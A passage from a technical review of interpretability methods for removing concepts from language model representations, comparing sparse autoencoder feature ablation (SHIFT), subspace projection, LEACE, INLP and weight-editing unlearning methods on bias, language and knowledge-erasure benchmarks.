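−fᵢ × ∂m/∂fᵢ

A single backward pass gives the gradient for every feature, which can be used to estimate the effect of ablating each one. This linear approximation underestimates effects in the early layers, so Marks and colleagues average the gradient over ten points between the feature's actual value and zero.

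If the output is a linear probe that reads the same layer as the SAE, no approximation is necessary. Karvonen and colleagues score each feature by

Iᵢ = (dᵢ · w)(average fᵢ for women − average fᵢ for men)

where w is the probe's weight vector. A feature scores highly only if its decoder direction affects the probe and its strength differs between the groups. Zeroing the feature narrows the gap between the two groups' average probe scores by exactly Iᵢ. Summed over all features, the scores equal the whole gap, apart from the part that lies in the reconstruction error.

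This formula needs gender labels, so it loses one of the advantages that supporters claim. Karvonen and colleagues also tried a version without labels. They ranked features by their effect on the biased occupation classifier and asked a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which of those features related to gender or occupation. Its agreement with human ratings was moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for occupation, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

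Farrell and colleagues compared feature activity on two collections of text, one about the unwanted topic and one general. They discarded any feature active on more than a small share of the general text, such as 1% of tokens, and kept the remaining features that were most often active on the topic text. This method doesn't require labeling individual sentences, but someone must already know the topic and collect text about it.

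All of these methods except the gradient and probe scores choose a feature by the text that activates it, which may be a poor guide to what the feature does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. Few features scored highly on both. Dropping features with weak output effects made steering (usually, amplifying a feature to change what the model writes) two to three times as effective. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found essentially no correlation between interpretability and usefulness among the features most effective for steering. Both results concern steering rather than ablation, but they weaken the argument that a person can choose the right features by interpreting them.

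### SHIFT

The best-known demonstration of feature ablation is SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming, which Marks and colleagues tested on the biographies. Their training set was the one described above, with only male professors and female nurses. They averaged a model's activations over all the tokens of a biography and trained a linear classifier on the result. SHIFT then has four steps:

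1. Use gradients to find the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on the biased data.
2. Have a person read each one and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero throughout the model.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data, using activations from the ablated model.

For Pythia-70M, the SAEs covered the embeddings, the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers, and the residual stream. The first step produced 67 features, of which Marks and colleagues judged 55 irrelevant. One of these 55 was active on female-related words in biographies of women and raised the probability of "husband" and "née", so they ablated it. They kept a feature that was active on "RN" and "nurse".

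They compared SHIFT with several alternatives. One ablated 55 random features. Another, concept bottleneck probing, gave the classifier only the similarity between a biography and 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". Two more used gender labels from the balanced data to choose the 55 features or neurons to ablate, an advantage SHIFT does not have. The last trained a classifier on the balanced data itself. In the results for Pythia-70M, the gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, with "nurse" counting as "woman", so 50% is ideal. The last column shows the accuracy for the worst-performing combination of gender and occupation.

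| Classifier | Occupation | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Random features ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
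| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A person who had seen no gender labels chose features at least as well as a procedure that used the labels. Ablating neurons worked less well because the neurons with the most influence on gender also carried information about occupation.

The random control is of limited value. Only a small fraction of an SAE's features are active on any given token, so ablating 55 random features would have little effect on most biographies. A control matched for activity would have been a harder test.

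In the larger Gemma-2-2B, ablating 43 of 46 features cut how often predictions matched gender from 81.9% to 51.5%. Occupation accuracy rose only from 67.7% to 76.0%, well below the concept bottleneck's 90.2%, because the ablation also damaged information about occupation. Retraining brought occupation accuracy to 95.0%, the same as training on balanced data.

These numbers show that the classifiers stopped relying on gender. They don't establish that the ablation removed gender from the activations, because Marks and colleagues did not fit a new gender probe afterward. The retrained classifiers offer some indirect evidence of removal, since they made almost no use of gender even though it still predicted every training label. But they could learn from occupation instead, so a faint gender signal may have remained.

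### Does the effect come from individual words?

Critics who repeated the Pythia experiment found that most of the improvement came from ablating the ten embedding features. Each of these depends on a single token, so it can respond to "she" but not to anything a sentence implies. Ablating only these ten gave 85.6% accuracy on occupation and 72.3% for the worst group, compared with 88.5% and 76% for all 55 features. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

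The critics then tried the task without SAEs. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biased biographies and trained a classifier on Pythia's layer 1. It reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% for the worst group. A classifier trained on layer 4, the layer Marks and colleagues had used, reached 86.5%. With another model, a classifier trained on the averaged embeddings of the edited text reached 92.7%, without using any of the model's later layers. The critics concluded that SHIFT might still be a good method but that this task is too easy to show it, because an SAE whose features matched only particular words would pass.

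Karvonen and colleagues had found the same pattern. Ablating only embedding features raised accuracy from 59% to 86%, and ablating only features in later layers raised it to 84%. But their results with a newer SAE design partly address the objection. With the older SAEs used in those tests, ablating features only in the residual stream after layers 3 and 4 gave 79%. With a TopK SAE, which keeps only the K strongest features for each token, ablating features in the residual stream after layer 4 alone gave 90%. So with a better dictionary, ablation can remove the classifier's reliance on gender late in the model, after earlier layers have mixed information between tokens. The layer-4 features may still do little more than carry the pronouns forward, so this result doesn't show that ablation works on a harder task.

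Deleting words also requires knowing which words to delete. The critics already knew that gender was the problem, but a person using SHIFT can learn this from the features. This helps when the cue is unknown, though the biographies can't demonstrate that advantage because everyone involved knew about the gender imbalance from the start.

Grammar gives better evidence that SAE features can capture more than individual words. To continue "The athlete that the managers like" correctly, a model must predict "does" rather than "do", which requires matching the verb to "athlete" instead of the nearer noun, "managers". Marks and colleagues found that ablating a few features could eliminate a model's ability to predict the right verb, even with every reconstruction error left in place. Achieving the same effect by ablating neurons took hundreds of them in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B. One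 Gemma feature was active throughout phrases with a plural main noun, except on singular nouns inside them, so it responded to the phrase's structure as well as each word's form.

### Ablation in a task with arbitrary words

Hoang and colleagues went further, using tasks in which the words' usual meanings don't help. In one, called Word Content, each prompt assigns arbitrary labels to sets of trigger words. For example, "produce" and "smell" together might mean "find". The prompt then lists "produce" and "smell" among several unrelated words, and the correct answer is "find". Other prompts use other words and labels, so no single word identifies the answer across the dataset.

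The researchers generated 50,000 examples from 1,000 prompt families, keeping only those that Gemma-2-2B answered correctly. They selected features that were active at the final token in at least 90% of all examples and, for at least 90% of the families, in at least 90% of the family's examples. This rule excludes features tied to particular words. They ablated the selected features together at the final token and added the reconstruction error back. As a control, they ran 20 ablations, each on the same number of other features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active.

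All three tested SAEs read the residual stream after layer 12 and had about 65,000 features each. One used the standard ReLU encoder, another was a TopK SAE, and the third was a Matryoshka SAE, which is also trained to reconstruct the activation from smaller, nested parts of its dictionary. Accuracy before ablation was 100% by construction.

| SAE | Features ablated | Accuracy afterwards | Average with matched random features |
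|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4% |
| TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Matryoshka | 14 | 19.9% | 94.7% |

The most striking result came from the TopK SAE, where nine of 65,000 features accounted for most of the model's success. The control rules out the possibility that removing any nine similarly active features would do as much damage. But the effect depended heavily on the choice of dictionary. After 25 ReLU features were ablated, the model was still right more than three-quarters of the time. Across four tasks and three SAEs, targeted ablation always did more harm than random ablation, but the drop ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points.

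It is less clear what the nine features represent. They were active whatever the correct label was, so they do not store a value as a gender feature does. Hoang and colleagues interpret such features as supporting an operation, like finding the relevant evidence in the prompt and producing the associated label. Some of them also turned up in other tasks. Of the TopK features selected for either Word Content or copying random sequences, 40% were common to both. Ablating them may therefore disable a general ability to use the prompt, and Hoang and colleagues did not test whether unrelated abilities survived. The experiment shows that a small set of features can be necessary for a behaviour, but not that those features isolate one concept.

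Hoang and colleagues ablated features one at a time and found that the effect on the model's output scores seldom pointed in the same direction across contexts. The subtraction always runs along dᵢ, but the later layers turn it into different changes depending on the rest of the text. Knowing a feature's label and that the feature matters is therefore not enough to predict what removing it will do to a new sentence.

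### Discovering a concept and acting on it

The argument for SAEs that has held up best is that they help find concepts, which need not involve editing them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that SAEs have disappointed on tasks that start from a known concept. In one evaluation of 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers using SAE features did no better than classifiers using the model's activations directly. In another evaluation, prompting and fine-tuning both beat SAEs at making a model write about a chosen subject. Peng and colleagues count the unlearning results of Farrell and colleagues among these disappointing results.

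One proposed explanation for the classification result is that an SAE computes its features from the activation, so the features cannot contain any information about the concept that the activation lacks. The SAE's imperfect reconstruction of the activation suggests that the features contain less. Someone with good labels therefore has little to gain from using the features instead of the activation.

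SAEs have done better when the goal is to discover an unknown concept. For example, to learn what makes people click on headlines, researchers can train an SAE on representations of the headlines, pick out the features that predict clicks and describe each in words. Raters found the resulting hypotheses more helpful than those from methods without an SAE. Mistakes also do less harm here. If a feature misses half the headlines about surprise, a researcher can label the headlines for surprise directly and check whether the pattern holds. Ablating the same feature would leave half the instances of the concept in place.

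SHIFT falls on both sides of this division. Reading the features is discovery, because the person doing it need not know the cue in advance, but the ablation that follows acts on a concept that is by then known. By Peng and colleagues' reasoning, the SAE is most valuable in the first step, and another method might do the second better.

Newer results cast some doubt on the claim that SAEs are poor tools for acting on known concepts, and Peng and colleagues themselves allow that SAEs may get better at this. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* reports that filtering features made SAEs competitive with supervised methods. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs with well-chosen and well-labelled features performed about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, on the same benchmark where SAEs had earlier done badly. Both papers suggest that some of the early failures came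 from choosing the wrong features. But steering can succeed with one feature that pushes the model strongly enough, whereas removal fails if any other feature, or the reconstruction error, still carries the concept.

Benchify, a company that uses a language model to write tests for code, wanted the model to stop using regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. Better prompts had not solved the problem. Suppressing the behaviour with SAE features worked better than using directions learned from labelled examples. One likely reason is that good labelled examples were hard to produce, though more skilful work might have produced them. The developers had not tried the obvious alternative of discarding any output that contained a regular expression and generating another.

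## The case for combining the two

Feature ablation needs an SAE to find the concept and then, at every token, to measure how much of it to subtract. A combined method needs the SAE only for the first step. It uses the SAE's features to choose a set of directions, then projects those directions out of every activation.

### One vector, several edits

Suppose an SAE has two features, with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Feature 1 represents the concept to remove and feature 2 represents something the model should keep. Their directions overlap, as many must in a dictionary with more features than dimensions. In one activation, feature 1 has strength 3, feature 2 has strength 2, and the reconstruction error is (0.5, 0, 1):

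h = 3d₁ + 2d₂ + (0.5, 0, 1) = (4.7, 1.6, 1)

A second text, which differs only in lacking the concept, produces (1.7, 1.6, 1). The edits change the two activations as follows:

| Edit | Text with the concept | Text without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4.7, 1.6, 1) | (1.7, 1.6, 1) |
| Ablate feature 1 | (1.7, 1.6, 1) | (1.7, 1.6, 1) |
| Ablate feature 1, but the encoder reads 2.5 | (2.2, 1.6, 1) | (1.7, 1.6, 1) |
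| Project out d₁ | (0, 1.6, 1) | (0, 1.6, 1) |
| Project out d₁ and d₂ | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

With a perfect encoder, ablation gives exactly the vector that the model would have had without the concept, and leaves the other text's vector unchanged. Projecting out d₁ also makes the two texts' vectors identical, but neither text would have produced the resulting vector. The projection deletes 4.7 units from the first coordinate, of which feature 1 contributed only 3. Feature 2 contributed 1.2, and the other 0.5 is reconstruction error.

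Those 1.2 units affect a later layer that reads feature 2 by taking the dot product with d₂. On the text without the concept, the projection lowers that dot product from 2.3 to 1.28. Feature 2 is still readable from the second coordinate, but the layer's weights use both coordinates. Projecting out both directions removes feature 2 entirely.

Ablation avoids this damage only to the extent that the encoder is accurate. If the encoder estimates the feature's activation as 2.5 instead of 3, half a unit of the concept remains, and a refitted probe can separate the two texts with a threshold at 1.95 on the first coordinate. Variation in feature 2 would not hide the difference, because x₁ − 0.75x₂ cancels everything written along d₂ and still differs by 0.5 between the two texts. If the encoder misses the feature altogether, all 3 units remain.

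Feature ablation subtracts only what the encoder detects at each token. Projection removes the learned subspace at every token without running a detector, so a detection error cannot leave the concept in place, but it also deletes whatever other features contribute to that subspace.

One compromise is to delete d₁ while protecting feature 2, but this can preserve part of the concept when the two directions overlap. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) proposes an edit of this kind for image embeddings, called Ortho. It makes the edited vector orthogonal to the erased concept directions and keeps its dot products with the others unchanged. In the example, h·d₂ is 4.1, and the smallest change that meets both conditions gives (0, 5.125, 1). The text without the concept becomes (0, 2.875, 1). The two vectors still differ because 1.8 of the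 4.1 units along d₂ came from feature 1, and the edit preserved them.

Another compromise keeps the ablation but adjusts its strength. *ESSI* (2026), which edits an image generator, subtracts only the chosen features' contributions, then checks the result with a probe trained on the raw activations, which can detect the concept even where those features miss it. If the probe still finds the concept in more than 5% of the image patches where it found it before, the method pushes the features further below zero, up to a fixed limit. In the example, subtracting 1.2 times the measured contribution would make up for the encoder's low reading. But a single multiplier can only correct an error that is proportionally the same everywhere, and it has no effect on tokens where the encoder misses the concept completely, because the measured contribution there is zero.

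### Selecting features, then projecting

Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, give up the encoder's token-by-token measurements. They wanted to remove gender from the image embeddings of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, so that image searches would return a fairer mix of men and women. Their method uses an SAE with 16,384 features and a set of images labelled by gender:

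1. Rank the features by how differently the encoder responds to images of men and women, and keep the top 16.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the encoder's 16 outputs.
3. Add up the 16 encoder directions, weighted by the classifier, to get a single direction.
4. Project that direction out of every embedding.

The test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The gender gap in the table is a KL divergence that measures how far the gender mix in the top 500 search results departs from that of the whole dataset. Zero means no difference. The last column shows how well a classifier could still identify hair colour for the combination of gender and hair colour on which it did worst, where 0.5 is chance. Every edit uses the same 16 features.

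| Edit | Gender gap | Hair colour (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Feature ablation | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Project out all 16 decoder directions | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Project out all 16 encoder directions | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Project out one combined decoder direction | 0.099 | 0.752 |
| Project out one combined encoder direction | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Feature ablation did the most damage to hair colour, although it is meant to be more precise. Bărbălau and colleagues suggest that the SAE's gender features are closer to "human and male" and "human and female" than to pure "male" and "female", so deleting both kinds also deletes traits that all the people share, including hair. The classifier in step 2 gives the two kinds of feature opposite signs, which cancels the shared part and leaves a direction from female to male. Removing this single direction spares hair colour almost completely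 but closes less of the gender gap.

Bărbălau and colleagues report that their projection method improves on standard SAE ablation by a factor of up to 3.2. That comparison favours the projection because it gives ablation a different set of features, chosen by a linear probe, and ablating those features made the fairness gap larger than in the unedited embeddings. When ablation used the same features as the projection, it reached a smaller gap, 0.061 against 0.079. The projection's advantage is that it improves fairness by a similar amount without losing information about hair colour.

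It is less clear why encoder directions should work better than decoder directions. An encoder direction is used to detect a feature, while a decoder direction is what the feature adds to the residual stream. Projecting out an encoder direction should therefore have the same weakness as projecting out a probe's weights. In the three-number example, an encoder direction of (1, −0.75, 0) responds to feature 1 but not feature 2. Projecting it out moves the two texts to (2.46, 3.28, 1) and (1.38, 1.84, 1), which a new probe can easily tell apart, whereas projecting out the decoder direction made them identical.

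On CelebA, the encoder directions nonetheless gave the smaller gender gap, and they did again on a second set of faces (0.042 against 0.105). But these scores only measure search results. Bărbălau and colleagues didn't fit a new gender probe to the edited embeddings, so we can't tell from their results which projection removes more of the concept.

Bărbălau and colleagues' best evidence for combining the methods is a comparison with an ordinary linear probe trained on the embeddings with the same labels. Projecting out that probe's direction slightly widened the gender gap, to 0.146. The combined encoder direction is also the weight vector of a linear probe, but it is restricted to mixtures of the 16 chosen encoder directions. They argue that this restriction stops the probe from exploiting accidental correlations in the labelled images, and that it should help most when labels are few or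 noisy. That is plausible, but a plain probe direction is a weak baseline for the reasons given earlier, and the paper's comparisons do not include difference of means or LEACE.

### SAE directions and LEACE on document embeddings

*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, November 2026) reports a more demanding comparison, using embeddings that represent a whole document as one vector. In one of its collections, each Swiss court decision has a summary in German, French and Italian. A search with the German summary should find the French one, but the embeddings place documents in the same language close together, so the right answer often ranks below unrelated German texts. Kiepura and colleagues aimed to remove information about language from the embeddings without using language labels.

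The SAE method, SAE-LEACE, sorts the embeddings into clusters automatically. It then picks the 32 features whose activity best predicts a document's cluster and uses LEACE to erase the embedding's coordinates along those features' decoder directions. On the Swiss summaries, the AUROC of a refitted linear probe for language fell from 0.999 to 0.616. The share of searches that ranked the matching summary in the top ten rose from 49% to 91%.

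Simply projecting out the same 32 decoder directions left the probe's AUROC at 0.998. The directions were identical, so the difference lies in what each edit deletes. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of the embeddings and d for a decoder direction. The covariance between the whole embedding x and its coordinate x·d is

Cov(x, x·d) = Σd

LEACE has to delete the vector Σd, which describes how the rest of the embedding changes when the coordinate along d changes, whereas projection deletes only d. Projecting out 32 of the embeddings' 384 dimensions leaves 352 in which language is still easy to detect. Kiepura and colleagues confirmed the explanation by orthogonally projecting out the 32 vectors Σd, which gave the same AUROC and search results as SAE-LEACE.

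In the three-number example, by contrast, projecting out d₁ was enough because the concept was written only along d₁. Anyone who projects out decoder directions assumes something similar about the model, and here that assumption failed badly.

The choice of SAE features mattered little. Thirty-two random features gave an AUROC of 0.630, against 0.616 for the chosen ones, and choosing them with the true language labels improved the result by at most 0.005. Random directions from outside the SAE did much worse, at 0.819. One likely reason the choice of features matters little is that multiplying d by Σ magnifies the part of d that lies along the directions in which the embeddings vary most. In this collection, the two directions of greatest variance contain 99% of the linear differences between the languages, so for many different choices of d, Σd lies mostly along those two directions.

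The SAE may not be necessary. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest variance without a dictionary. Deleting the top two directions gave an AUROC of 0.634 and put the right summary in the top ten 97% of the time, a better search result than SAE-LEACE achieved with 32 directions. LEACE applied directly to the automatic clusters did as well as LEACE with the true language labels, with an AUROC of 0.577 and the right summary in the top ten 97% of the time.

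To control for the size of the edit, Kiepura and colleagues also deleted enough principal components from each collection (between 18 and 23) to move the embeddings at least as far, in mean squared distance, as SAE-LEACE did. In the table, usefulness is the share of searches that return the match in the top ten, except for the policy documents, where it measures how well clusters match topics. The unwanted variable is language in the first three rows and the source of the document in the others.

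| Documents | AUROC, SAE-LEACE | AUROC, PCA | Usefulness, SAE-LEACE | Usefulness, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss court summaries | 0.616 | 0.600 | 0.914 | 0.882 |
| Swiss laws | 0.674 | 0.665 | 0.939 | 0.926 |
| News in four languages | 0.702 | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.814 |
| US Supreme Court summaries | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| The same, with another embedding model | 0.840 | 0.789 | 0.713 | 0.735 |
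| US policy documents | 0.713 | 0.687 | 0.284 | 0.215 |

PCA left less of the unwanted variable in every row, although the difference for the news articles is within the margin of error. SAE-LEACE kept the embeddings more useful in three rows, PCA did so clearly in one, and the other two are effectively ties. Much of the SAE's apparent contribution therefore came from making a large edit. The SAE may still have a real advantage on the policy documents and the Swiss texts, but only in keeping the embeddings useful.

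There is less reason to delete the largest components when labels are available. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), an earlier study of the same problem, found that removing principal components helped less consistently than LEACE and badly hurt performance on a general embedding benchmark. All these results concern finished document embeddings. The balance of benefit and damage could be different in a residual stream, where later layers still have to use the vector.

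### Whether the features' own coordinates matter

Projecting out a set of SAE features removes everything in the span of their directions. Any other vectors with the same span would give the same projection, so this edit uses the SAE only to choose a subspace. It makes no use of how the SAE divides that subspace into features, even if that division is valuable.

Ma, Mei and Sala tested the division directly in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (October 2026). For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features and subtracted the contributions of randomly chosen subsets, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, including the reconstruction error. They measured how each subset affected one output, such as the model's preference for "he" over "she" or for the correct form of a verb. Then they tested how well they could predict that effect by adding up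 a separate effect for each feature.

For comparison, they replaced the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them that spanned the same subspace and had the same sum. With three contributions a, b and c, one such replacement is

- −⅓a + ⅔b + ⅔c
- ⅔a − ⅓b + ⅔c
- ⅔a + ⅔b − ⅓c

The mixtures still add up to a + b + c, so removing all of them has the same effect as removing all the original pieces. Any difference must come from removing some pieces and keeping others. The rotations also preserve the average squared size of the edits, so the difference can't be explained by the mixtures being larger changes.

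Across three models and six behaviours, the simple sum worked better for the SAE's features than for the mixtures in all 18 comparisons. In Mistral-7B, it left 2.2% of the variation in verb agreement unexplained for the features and 12.0% for the mixtures. For gendered pronouns, the figures were 2.4% and 14.1%. Some gaps were tiny, though. For number comparison in Mistral-7B, the sum left 6.5% unexplained for the features and 6.6% for the mixtures, and it worked better for the features on only 54% of prompts.

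This supports removing features selectively. If their effects roughly add up, testing features one at a time gives a fair idea of what ablating several will do, which would be harder with arbitrary directions in the same subspace. The estimate isn't exact, since Ma and colleagues found that allowing for interactions between pairs of features improved predictions in all 18 settings. Random mixtures of 16 unrelated features are also an easy standard to beat, because nobody would expect an arbitrary blend of "plural" and "legal text" to behave like a unit. Directions learned from labels might have additive effects too.

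### Making the edit permanent

Projection has a practical advantage for a developer who releases a model's weights, because it can be built into them. Let w be a unit vector and P = I − wwᵀ the matrix that projects it out. In the standard transformer design, the developer can apply P to every weight matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream, in both the embedding and the sublayers. The stream then never has a component along w. The result is exactly the same as projecting after every addition to the stream, but requires no extra computation when the model runs. An affine edit's constant needs to be added only once, at the embedding.

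Feature ablation has no such shortcut, because the encoder's activation function is not linear. Suppose the encoder computes 3 for one activation and −3 for another, and then replaces negative numbers with zero. Ablation subtracts 3d from the first activation and nothing from the second. Halfway between them the encoder computes 0, so ablation again subtracts nothing. An affine map would subtract 1.5d there, since it always sends midpoints to midpoints, so no fixed matrix can reproduce the ablation. The developer has to ship an extra component, which anyone with the model's weights can delete. In the simplest case, this component is one neuron per feature, with the encoder's weights as its input weights and −d as its output weights.

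Several methods try to get around this by using features to guide a change to the weights. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one called SSPU. It compares feature activity on text about an unwanted topic with activity on general text, then forms a "relevant" subspace from the decoder directions most associated with the topic and an "irrelevant" subspace from those least associated with it. Fine-tuning pushes the model's activations on the unwanted topic towards a random vector in the irrelevant subspace and keeps its activations on general text near their old values. A penalty discourages weight changes outside the relevant subspace.

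Despite its name, the method never projects the topic out of the activations. The penalty discourages weight changes in other directions but does not prevent them. The construction also does not ensure that the irrelevant subspace is orthogonal to the topic's directions, although the paper describes it that way. It makes the directions within each subspace orthogonal to one another, but a direction from one subspace can overlap with a direction from the other, as d₁ and d₂ do.

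Wang and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of cybersecurity from two models, using multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing gives about 25%. They compared SSPU with negative clamping of a single feature, and with RMU, a fine-tuning method that pushes activations towards a random vector without using an SAE. They also tested unrelated abilities, including school mathematics:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B: security | Gemma-2-2B: maths | Llama-3.1-8B: security | Llama-3.1-8B: maths |
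|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.6% | 43.8% | 46.0% | 77.3% |
| Negative clamping | 29.9% | 0% | 34.6% | 0% |
| RMU | 27.1% | 39.8% | 26.2% | 1.2% |
| SSPU | 23.9% | 42.1% | 26.1% | 23.4% |

SSPU gives good results on Gemma, but on Llama it removed more than two-thirds of the model's mathematical ability, though RMU removed nearly all of it. The penalty seems to help on Llama. In a version with smaller subspaces, switching it off cut accuracy on a broad test of knowledge from 64% to 24%, which is close to guessing. It is unclear how much of that protection comes from the features, since any penalty that holds weights near their old values should prevent some damage. Repeating the test with a random subspace of the same size would distinguish the features' contribution from the general effect of such a penalty.

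*CRISP* (2025) also fine-tunes the model, training it to suppress features that are more active on the unwanted text than on text to be kept. *PEAK* (2026) does much the same for image generators. The worked example implies a risk in training against an encoder. Once the encoder stops responding, the training target is met, but the concept may have moved into the part of the activation that the SAE cannot rebuild.

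Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, avoid fine-tuning. Their method, PISCES, starts from the fact that an MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each hidden neuron:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

The strengths aᵢ depend on the text, but the vectors vᵢ are rows of a weight matrix. PISCES applies an SAE trained on the MLP's outputs to these vectors. It looks for features that raise or lower the probability of words related to the concept, and a person checks the list. It then finds the vectors that contain those features most strongly, sets the features to a negative value in each, rebuilds the vectors and writes them back into the model. The encoder runs once, on the weights, and is not needed afterwards. The edit is still conditional in a different sense, because an altered vector has an effect only when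 its neuron is active.

The tests covered 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium. After the edit, Gemma-2-2B answered questions about them with 14% of its original accuracy and Llama-3.1-8B with 8%, while both kept at least 84% of their accuracy on similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings*. RMU came close to this on Llama, with 8% on the concepts and 87% on similar subjects. The methods differed more when Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge with further fine-tuning, again on text without the answers. Llama recovered 65% of its original accuracy after PISCES and 93% after RMU. On Gemma, a fact-editing method called MEMIT resisted relearning about as well as PISCES, but the model had kept only 38% of its accuracy on similar subjects.

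That comparison did not include a subspace projection folded into the weights, so it leaves open whether features are the best guide to a lasting edit. PISCES is also limited by which concepts the SAE captures well. It did well on golf and baseball, which had clear features in the dictionary, but worse on uranium, which lacked them. The model tended to lose more general knowledge when a concept needed more features, probably because every rebuilt vector adds a little reconstruction error to the weights.

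## How many features or directions must go

R-LACE removed one direction from BERT's representations of the biographies, which stopped linear classifiers from recovering gender. SHIFT ablated 55 features to stop a Pythia classifier from relying on gender in the same dataset. Comparing these counts doesn't show how much more of Pythia represents gender, because they depend on different things. The number of directions depends on how many classes the labels distinguish and where the average activation of each class lies. The number of features depends on how a particular SAE divides activations into dictionary entries, how many parts of the model have an SAE, and how the features are selected.

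Features and directions are also different units. If an SAE has two features with the same decoder direction, one active on "she" and the other on "her", removing both counts as two features but only one direction.

### The smallest number of directions

For a concept with C classes, LEACE deletes at most C − 1 directions. Let p_j be the share of examples in class j, μ_j the mean activation of that class and μ the overall mean. The covariance between the activations and membership of class j is

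σ_j = p_j(μ_j − μ)

With C classes, *LEACE*'s condition on the edit's matrix, Pσ = 0, must hold for every σ_j. These C vectors sum to zero because the weighted average of the class means is the overall mean, so they span at most C − 1 dimensions. P must delete that whole span, so no affine edit can succeed by removing fewer directions than the span has dimensions.

Erasing gender with two labels means removing one direction, and erasing the 28 occupations in the biographies means removing up to 27. Fewer are needed when the class means lie in a lower-dimensional space. Seven weekdays could require removing six directions, but two are enough if their means lie exactly in the plane of the circle described earlier.

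The minimum number of directions rises if the concept has to be unreadable within each group separately. For example, if gender must be unreadable among nurses and also among surgeons, the edit has to delete a difference of means for each occupation. With G groups and C concept classes, the edit may have to delete G(C − 1) directions.

### Why INLP needs more rounds

INLP took 35 rounds to remove gender from the GloVe word vectors, although deleting one direction would have equalised the class means. It needed the extra rounds because it deletes a probe's weight vector, which usually lies at some angle θ to the difference of means. Each deletion therefore shrinks the difference only to sin θ times its previous length, and the next probe can use what remains.

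Suppose women and men differ equally along two uncorrelated directions with variances 1 and 9. A least-squares probe divides each difference by the variance, so the noisier direction gets one-ninth the weight of the other. The resulting weight vector is about 39 degrees from the difference of means, and removing it in the first round leaves 62% of that difference.

For least-squares probes, we can work out exactly how many rounds it takes to equalise the means of two classes. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations and σ their covariance with the label. The first weight vector is proportional to Σ⁻¹σ. Each later weight vector w satisfies Σw = σ + v, where v is some combination of the directions already deleted, so

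w = Σ⁻¹σ + Σ⁻¹v

The second round therefore adds Σ⁻²σ, the third Σ⁻³σ, and so on. The means become equal only once some combination of these vectors equals σ. That takes one round for each distinct variance among the principal components that σ overlaps. The four-point data have two such components with different variances, so INLP needed two rounds. In a 768-dimensional residual stream where every component has a different variance and σ overlaps all of them, INLP would need 768 rounds, which would delete the entire activation.

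In practice INLP stops much sooner, once the remaining signal is too weak for a new probe to beat always guessing the majority class. The number of rounds depends on the stopping rule and on how the probe was trained. For example, a heavy penalty on large weights turns the weight vector towards the difference of means, so the first round removes more. A count of 35 rounds is therefore weak evidence of how many dimensions gender occupies.

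### One direction against 32

Cho, Wu and colleagues (*The Confidence Manifold*, 2026) used both methods to remove the same concept, whether an answer is correct. They gave each model a TruthfulQA question with a correct or an incorrect answer and recorded the residual stream at the last token. TruthfulQA is a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The table gives the AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

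| Model | Before | After R-LACE, one direction | After INLP, 32 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.766 | 0.482 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.792 | 0.505 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.941 | 0.479 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.918 | 0.498 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.908 | 0.505 | 0.75 |

The comparison is fair only if both columns come from refitted probes. The INLP scores almost certainly come from refitted probes, because INLP trains a new probe at every round, and an old probe gives every example the same output once its direction is removed. In GPT-2, the AUROC on the training data fell only from 1.00 to 0.94 after the first round, so a new probe could still separate the classes. Where Cho and colleagues report the R-LACE scores, they don't say whether they refitted the probe. If they reused the old one, those scores alone don't show that a new probe would fail. The theorem about equal means predicts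 that a new probe would fail, at least on the data used to fit the projection, if R-LACE found the difference of means.

GPT-2's probe scored perfectly on its training set but only about 0.8 on other questions, which also suggests why INLP made such slow progress. Much of the probe's weight vector must have reflected chance patterns in the training examples, so deleting it removed little of the real difference between correct and incorrect answers.

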